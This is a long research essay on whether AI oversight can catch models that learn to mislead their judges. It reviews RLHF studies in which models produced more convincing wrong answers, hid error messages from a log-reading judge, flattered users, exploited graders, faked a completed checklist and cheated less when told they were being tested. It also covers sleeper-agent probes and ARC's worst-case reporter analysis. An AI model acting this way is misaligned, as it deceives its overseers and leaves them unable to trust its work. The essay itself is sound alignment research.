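In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also misleads people. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size solved algorithmic problems.

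The researchers trained two policies for the reading task. One used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

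Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
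|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing on the same questions. The evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

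In the reading task, both the original model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable. One argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. It argued for one answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other.

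The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. The programs also contained fewer of the slips that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Some of them passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

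To check whether the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained policies that earned a reward only for correct answers. These policies became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. The programming result is more informative, because evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was right. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer.

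### What the reading task can show

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models were never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, their policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

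Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. This doesn't rule out misleading arguments, since Wen and colleagues had found that approval could rise while accuracy barely changed. Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

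The original researchers defend both choices in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. The second point is reasonable, because ELK is about supervisors who can't check the facts. But ELK also assumes that the model knows something the judge doesn't, and for most of these questions the policy had no way to know the answer. So the reading results show that training can make a model's guesses more persuasive, but not that a policy will give a convincing falsehood when it knows the truth.

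The programming results are stronger, though they have flaws. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

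### A probe for planted deception

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the RLHF model's wrong programs. The probe came from earlier work on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately finetuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe compares a model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. On the RLHF model it did little better than chance, even when the researchers used a small neural network as the probe and tried many settings.

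A sleeper agent writes bad code under conditions clearly defined in training, and the probe may detect the switch to that behavior. An RLHF model may have no separate mode for writing wrong programs, and a model of this size may often have no internal signal that its program is wrong. The result is good evidence that success on planted deception doesn't carry over to mistakes that ordinary training encourages, but it doesn't show whether the model's activations contain information about which programs are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on programs labeled right or wrong by the full set of tests, then apply it to new programs that fooled the evaluators.

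### A judge who sees only part of what happened

A policy can gain from misleading its judge even if the judge reasons sensibly about the evidence it has. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes a judge who sees only part of what an AI agent does. The judge forms a belief about what happened and rates the agent's work by its expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then produces the policy whose work looks best to the judge, which may not be the policy that does the best work.

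In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The judge reads only a log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. Suppose the judge sees a log that mentions only the drivers and thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

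| What happens after the drivers are installed | True value | What the log shows | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the agent shows the error | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| The agent doesn't try to install CUDA | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |

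If the installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows errors earns 3.5 points on average, and the judge's ratings also average 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns only 3.0, but the judge's ratings average 4.5, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the best policy because the judge overestimates it more.

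A more suspicious judge can prevent this. If the judge thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that the missing message means a hidden failure, training no longer favors hiding errors. But suspicion can also cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. A judge who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that choice at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and showing any error earns only −2.5 on average, but the judge rates it correctly, so training favors it over stopping. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy does worse work to avoid being underrated.

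Their main theorem applies when a given state of the world always looks the same to the judge. If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second. The same problems affect direct preference optimization (DPO), even though it uses no separate reward model. The theorem assumes that training finds the highest-scoring policy, so it describes the incentive but doesn't predict how far a real training run will follow it.

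### Correcting for what the judge believed

If developers knew what the judge believed, they could treat the feedback as a rating of the behavior the judge thought had occurred, rather than the behavior that actually occurred. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early OpenAI experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and evaluators approved. A system that accounted for this illusion could infer that the evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the ball, and would not reward it for merely appearing to.

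Lang, Foote and colleagues told the reward learner exactly what the simulated judge believed in four versions of their software examples where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. This fixed three of them, though they attribute one of those fixes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent has turned off error messages, so the judge's feedback can't determine separate values for the two cases.

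Lang and Forré extend the approach to judges who see everything but don't understand all of it. They describe behavior by its features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Suppose an evaluator gives 2 points to a valid program and −3 to a valid program with a security flaw that the evaluator notices. The flaw must then be worth −5. If the evaluator misses the flaw in another program and gives it 2 points, a system that knows the evaluator missed it can correct the score to −3. But if the evaluator never notices a security flaw, the feedback is consistent with any value for security flaws, including a positive one.

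In practice, nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré propose using two versions of a capable model, one that represents what actually happened and one that represents what the evaluator thinks happened. To correct for the evaluator's mistakes, developers would train a linear probe to predict the evaluator's scores from the second version's activations, then apply the same probe to the first version's. The second version is a deliberately built human simulator. Developers could create it by instructing the model to think like a typical evaluator, finetuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable copy. If the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, they could show the model only what the evaluator saw.

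The proposal is entirely theoretical, and Lang and Forré consider the model of the evaluator its most speculative part. A model told to think like an evaluator may still represent a flaw that the evaluator would miss, just as Mallen and colleagues' quirky models still represented the correct answer when they gave Bob's answer. The probe could then learn that security flaws earn high scores, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent. The theory also assumes that the value of a behavior is a weighted sum of its features. As the programming example shows, evaluators must also, at least some of the time, notice each kind of problem that can occur.

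### Users and automated graders as judges

The best-known case from a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and soon withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

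OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, describes testers who thought the model seemed slightly "off". But users responded well to it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. The A/B tests and the new reward both measured what users liked in the short term, so a model that had learned to win users' immediate approval would do well on both.

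The episode shows that training on approval can cause problems at a large scale, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It is weaker evidence that the policy learned to exploit mistakes in users' judgment, because several changes went into the update at once and some users may have recognized the flattery and liked it anyway. Chandna and colleagues also point out that users' ratings differ from those of paid annotators, so the case may not show what happens in ordinary RLHF.

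Developers also report that models exploit automated graders, as some of Anthropic's AI agents did while searching for weak-to-strong methods. Lang and Forré mention an earlier experiment in which a language model edited a file, undetected by its automated evaluator, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. The researchers who ran that experiment designed the flawed rewards themselves, so it shows that a model can learn this behavior but doesn't measure how often it happens in production.

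### Has the policy become a human simulator?

A policy can fool a judge without predicting what the judge will believe, so it need not be a human simulator. Picking the best-scoring of 4,096 answers exploits a reward model's mistakes even though the model that wrote the answers has learned nothing about the judge. Reinforcement learning may similarly teach a policy habits that score well, such as a confident tone or invented statistics. The theory of partial observation doesn't establish whether a policy predicts the judge's beliefs, because it describes which behavior training rewards and not how the policy produces it.

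The best evidence for a simulator in these studies is that the wrong programs passed tests that evaluators wrote later. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. But the evaluators' tests and the training tests were both simple, so a program that works on simple inputs would pass both, even if the policy had learned nothing about evaluators. Researchers could check this by running the same programs on equally simple tests that people rarely think to write. The programs should do better on the tests people choose if the policy predicts its evaluators, and about equally well on both if it has only learned to handle simple inputs.

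A more general test would change the judge. Researchers could train a policy against several judges with different known blind spots, stating in each prompt what the judge can and can't check. They could then tell the policy about a new judge whose blind spot never appeared in training. If the policy predicts what a judge will believe, its wrong answers should move to the new blind spot without further training. If it has only learned which answers score well, it should keep making its old mistakes, many of which the new judge would catch.

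The test should use only questions that the policy answers correctly when no judge is involved, since otherwise a wrong answer may come from ignorance. There is some evidence that models give answers they know to be wrong. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o1, which found that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. Researchers could also look for a representation of the judge's likely verdict in the policy's activations and alter it. If the policy relies on that prediction, its answers should change to suit the altered verdict. Finding the representation would not be enough, because a model can represent what people believe without using it to choose its answer.

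## Why good results in current experiments may not carry over to the worst case

Christiano and colleagues want a way to train a reporter that works no matter how the prediction model represents the world. They test ideas in a game between two players. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the prediction model works and how people answer questions. The builder then says which reporter the method should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad one it could produce instead. The builder can win by showing that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would avoid the bad reporter. Otherwise the method has failed, even if the story is unlikely.

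The breaker's counterexample counts only if the bad reporter's answer is clearly wrong and the model both understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. A fake diamond on the pedestal qualifies, because a model that predicts the swap in order to forecast the picture knows that the real diamond is gone. Whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece doesn't qualify, because the answer is open to dispute.

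Under these rules, a counterexample only has to describe a possible failure, so an experiment in which 95% of students learn the truth does not refute it. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also think the standard speeds up research, since they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

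A developer deciding whether to use a model also needs to know how likely failure is, and average results help estimate that. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. If a misaligned AI system searches for a harmful action that its reviewers will miss, the existence of one such action may be enough for failure, because the system will probably find it. But gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models, so if half the models it might find are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Experiments on students and probes help estimate how often ordinary training produces something like a human simulator. Whether that estimate holds for future models depends on how those models and their training conditions differ from those in today's experiments.

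### Future models will know their supervisors better

Language models get a lot of practice at predicting people, because people write much of their training text. The students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments had no comparable practice at predicting their supervisors, which were smaller models. Burns and colleagues point out that the students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model, and call this difference imitation saliency. They expect human supervisors' mistakes to be easier to copy. Their test with the supervisor's verdict written into the prompt suggests how much that could matter.

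By 2026, models could often guess what a test was for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The agents' behavior therefore depended on what they thought the evaluators were looking for, which is closer to modeling a grader than to just noticing a test.

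One recent model does seem to respond to the mention of a test. In a very tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Since the line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, this result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

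On other tasks, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. Automated graders marked these solutions as cheating, and peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. The descriptions satisfied a human reader for a while when the code would not have, but this doesn't show that the model predicted the reader's reaction.

Anthropic checks its models' internals, as well as what they write, for signs that they are aware of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how far the model's awareness of being in a test shaped a choice. Anthropic's system card reports high scores for 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the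 company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Models can also identify specific tests. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a web search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

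All this makes it risky to assume that future students will imitate as poorly as the ones in OpenAI's experiments. But noticing a test is different from learning a supervisor's mistakes, and these studies didn't train models on wrong labels to see how many they would copy. A model can also represent what people believe without using it to judge what is true, as Llama seemed to do with beliefs from earlier eras.

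A more direct test would be to train a student on a large amount of its weak supervisor's writing and then repeat the weak-to-strong experiment. If the student copied many more of the supervisor's mistakes than it did originally, the original results were too optimistic. Burns and colleagues also suggest having third-graders supervise the strongest models, to see whether human supervisors produce similar results.

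### Knowledge the student may already have read

The students may also have seen the answers before. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appear in some form in the text used to pretrain their models, a problem they call pretraining leakage. Weak labels may easily bring out what a student has read but fail to bring out knowledge that no one has written down. A similar leak may have helped on the ChatGPT preference data, where students did better after first training on the text of the answers, some of which people or stronger models may have written.

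Burns and colleagues used images to test whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that a student never saw labeled. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The students were linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned to represent images without any labels. The researchers trained each probe on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and tested it on another 10,000 images.

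| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This is a good reply to the worry about leakage, because both students clearly beat their supervisor on a task for which their pretraining had included no labels. However, the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap. Training on AlexNet's labels instead of correct ones lowered its accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the weaker student.

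We also learn less from this experiment about copying than about leakage. The results include accuracy and PGR but not the share of AlexNet's mistakes that the probes repeated. A linear probe on DINO's features may be unable to reproduce many of those mistakes, whereas a student that matches its teacher exactly is no more accurate than the teacher. The students' knowledge was learned without labels, but it was not superhuman, because people chose ImageNet's categories and can recognize them in photographs.

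### Someone has to know the answers

Nearly every experiment on this question stays within human knowledge, because the researchers need correct answers to score the student. This matters because a human simulator could simulate well-informed people. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help people do science, so that those people understand more and can label harder cases. A reporter trained on their labels could learn to predict what the best-informed people would say with that help.

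Such a reporter would still fail if the model had learned something that even these people did not know. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen because training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than doing science. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

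The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in proposals to train a model on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would eventually learn the truth. The model might instead learn to predict what a judge slightly better than the last one in the series would say. Similarly, a student in a weak-to-strong experiment that scores well against an expert answer key may only have learned to answer like an expert.

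Simulations such as Roger and colleagues' vault partly address this problem. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and a reporter that is honest about a simulation may not be honest about the real world. Researchers could also collect questions where a laboratory measurement later proved experts' confident predictions wrong, then test whether a student trained on the experts' answers answers those questions correctly. This test can't cover the cases where ELK is most worrying, because in those cases nothing ever settles the question.

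### Models that represent the world in unfamiliar terms

Many concepts in probe experiments are simple, such as whether a review is positive or a city is in a particular country. Linear probes can often read them from a model's activations, though not perfectly. A model that makes predictions in very different terms from ours might need a much more complicated translator.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to three simple rules. The AI system models every cell, but people see only how many cells are on in each large block. They explain these counts in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, a direct translator needs a description of the exact pattern of cells that forms it, while a human simulator needs only a description of how people expect it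 to look and move.

The pattern of a five-cell object is short and easy to learn. If an object covers a million cells, the translator might need about a million bits to store the pattern, while a description of how the object moves might be hardly any longer than for the small object. A training method that prefers simple solutions could therefore produce the translator when objects are small and the simulator when they are large.

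The advice to probe early or middle layers, which worked fairly well on the quirky models, has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing reporters that rely on late stages of the model's computation. In their counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, the model may be able to predict that viewers will think the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the robber will take it. The penalty then favors the simulator, which needs only the earlier prediction.

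These problems may appear late or not at all. Christiano and colleagues concede that a model that represents the world at ever lower levels of physics isn't particularly realistic. They also expect real models to be messier than the tidy ones in their examples, which might delay the failure. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works up to a billion parameters in tidy models and up to a trillion in messy ones.

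John Wentworth's more optimistic hypothesis is that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions". Burns and colleagues mention it because such concepts would be easier to elicit. There is good reason to expect language models in particular to represent human concepts, since those concepts help predict human text. But a model could represent human concepts for that purpose and still make its most useful predictions in some other way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that forecasts society from unfamiliar principles that never refer to what individual people want or believe.

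### More labels and more optimization

Students in current experiments usually train on a limited number of labels and then answer a fixed set of questions. Both conditions probably make the results look better. Training students on ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many labels would show whether they copy more of their supervisors' errors, as the calculation in bits predicts for systematic errors.

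Optimization is a separate problem, because a reporter that scores well on a fixed test can still make rare mistakes, and a search over plans can find them. Suppose a reporter correctly detects 3,000 hidden thefts in a row. A reporter that missed one theft in a thousand would have only a 5% chance of doing this, so its true miss rate is probably lower. But if the SmartVault searches through 100,000 plans that lose the diamond, a reporter with a miss rate just below one in a thousand would still miss nearly 100 of them. The search favors plans that look good, so it may well choose one of those.

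Burns and colleagues write that researchers still need to test what happens when a policy is trained against a reward model that generalized well from weak labels. This test matters because Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs fooled more of their evaluators after training. Researchers could increase the optimization pressure in stages, for example by choosing the highest-scoring of 10, 100 and then 1,000 answers, and measure when higher scores stop meaning more correct answers.

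### A student with aims of its own

Christiano and colleagues also consider a model that plans. Such a model might answer honestly in training only because honest answers score well. They think a powerful enough model would probably recognize questions that could not have come from the training set, and would quite possibly behave badly on them. It could imitate its supervisor or tell the truth for as long as that served its aims.

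Researchers can treat an ordinary student's test answers as a sample of how it will answer similar questions later. Test results are weaker evidence about a student that recognizes tests and has a reason to pass them, because it may behave differently everywhere else. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that removing some of the strategies a misaligned model could use to get through training achieves little, because the model can use another. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea how hard ELK will be for models that plan. Translating between unfamiliar concepts might be half of the remaining difficulty or only 5% of it.

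Fable 5.2 behaved as we would expect such a student to, cheating less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. But it would also do this if it had learned that benchmarks penalize shortcuts, without any longer-term aim. Hsu and Arnesen's results are harder to explain as concealment. All six of their models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. A model that was hiding bad behavior from evaluators should do better in evaluations than in real use.

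### The case for closing the gaps gradually

Burns and colleagues regard the differences between their experiments and future conditions as problems to fix one by one. Researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the result holds. When they removed labels from pretraining, the DINO students still beat their supervisor, so leakage can't explain all of the improvement. The improvement nearly vanished when they made the supervisor's verdict visible, so imitation remains a serious concern. Experiments that come steadily closer to the real problem could show which differences matter long before anyone builds a superhuman model.

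Burns and colleagues don't think high benchmark scores would be enough. They also want to know when and why a method works, and whether researchers can estimate its errors without knowing the correct answers. They propose moving from yes-or-no questions to questions that need complicated written answers, which are closer to what people will ask of these models.

Many machine learning researchers also expect gradual progress to help. A model that is honest early in training may stay honest because that requires only small changes, while becoming dishonest requires a large one. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals based on this idea. In these proposals, developers would train a series of slightly more capable prediction models, each with its own reporter, and favor reporters that differ little from the previous one.

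Suppose adapting a translator to the next model takes 100 bits and replacing it with a simulator takes 5,000. A learner that prefers small changes will keep the translator at every step, even though the adaptations add up to 20,000 bits after 200 steps. A learner that started from scratch with the final model would choose the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a model that develops a completely new way of making predictions. The model might give the new predictions very little weight at first, so its behavior would still change smoothly, but the translator would have to learn to interpret the new method from scratch. If that takes 8,000 bits, a simulator that takes 5,000 is a simpler addition. Training could then produce a mixed reporter that reports accurately on information from the old method but uses the simulator for information from the new one. Developers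 who rely on gradual progress would therefore need to check that the model's internal methods, as well as its scores, change gradually.

### What ARC would try in practice

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they were handed a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspicious if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training and fails later is most likely acting as a human simulator. So when reporters disagree, the researchers would trust the one that gives an alarming answer a person would not have given. One direct translator might be enough, even if all the others were simulators. This rule would fail if training rewarded reporters for alarming answers, or for disagreeing for its own sake.

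How much adding reporters helps depends on whether they fail in different ways. If ten reporters each miss 30% of thefts independently, all ten will miss only about six thefts in a million, but if all ten simulate the same person, they will miss the same 30%. Adding reporters also increases false alarms. If ten reporters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless plans independently, at least one of them will flag nearly 10% of those plans.

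Christiano and colleagues would therefore vary the training as much as possible, using labels from people who make different mistakes, a small set of extremely careful labels, and cases designed to be hard for a simulator but easy for a reporter with information about what happened. They would combine these with different penalties on complexity and computation time, and use methods such as debate to improve the human judgments. They would also withhold some of the reporters' training data from the prediction model, so that it couldn't reliably predict what the evaluators could detect. That precaution looks more important now that models can often infer a test's purpose.

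They think this combination could plausibly work in practice for models that represent the world in unfamiliar terms. They expect it would almost certainly fail for large models that plan, unless more research is done.

### Do failures tell us more than successes?

Most experiments are easier than the worst case, so it seems reasonable to give more weight to their failures than to their successes. A method that fails on a simple concept, with few labels and no optimization against it, will probably not do better when the concept is complicated and a policy is searching for mistakes. A success in the same conditions leaves the difficult cases untested. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem of models learning misaligned personas in training.

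This reasoning is less reliable when an experiment is easier in one way and harder in another. A small model may be worse than a future one at predicting its supervisor, which makes it less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But it also knows less, so it may fail because it has no better answer. This happened in much of Wen and colleagues' reading task, and a more capable model with the full stories might not fail in the same way.

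Some failures come from the test itself. Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in evaluations than in real use, so a developer who looked only at the evaluations would have been too pessimistic. Writing the supervisor's verdict into the prompt also makes it easier to copy than usual. A method that fails this test might therefore still work on ordinary mistakes, and one that passes would have avoided copying even when it was unusually easy.

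A success can also disprove a general claim. The DINO students show that training on weak labels can work even when the student saw no labels in pretraining. Successes can't refute ARC's claim in the same way, because ARC claims only that a method could fail in some possible case. But a developer choosing between two methods for an existing model may learn more from a success on a deliberately difficult test than from a failure on a test that barely resembles the model's actual work.
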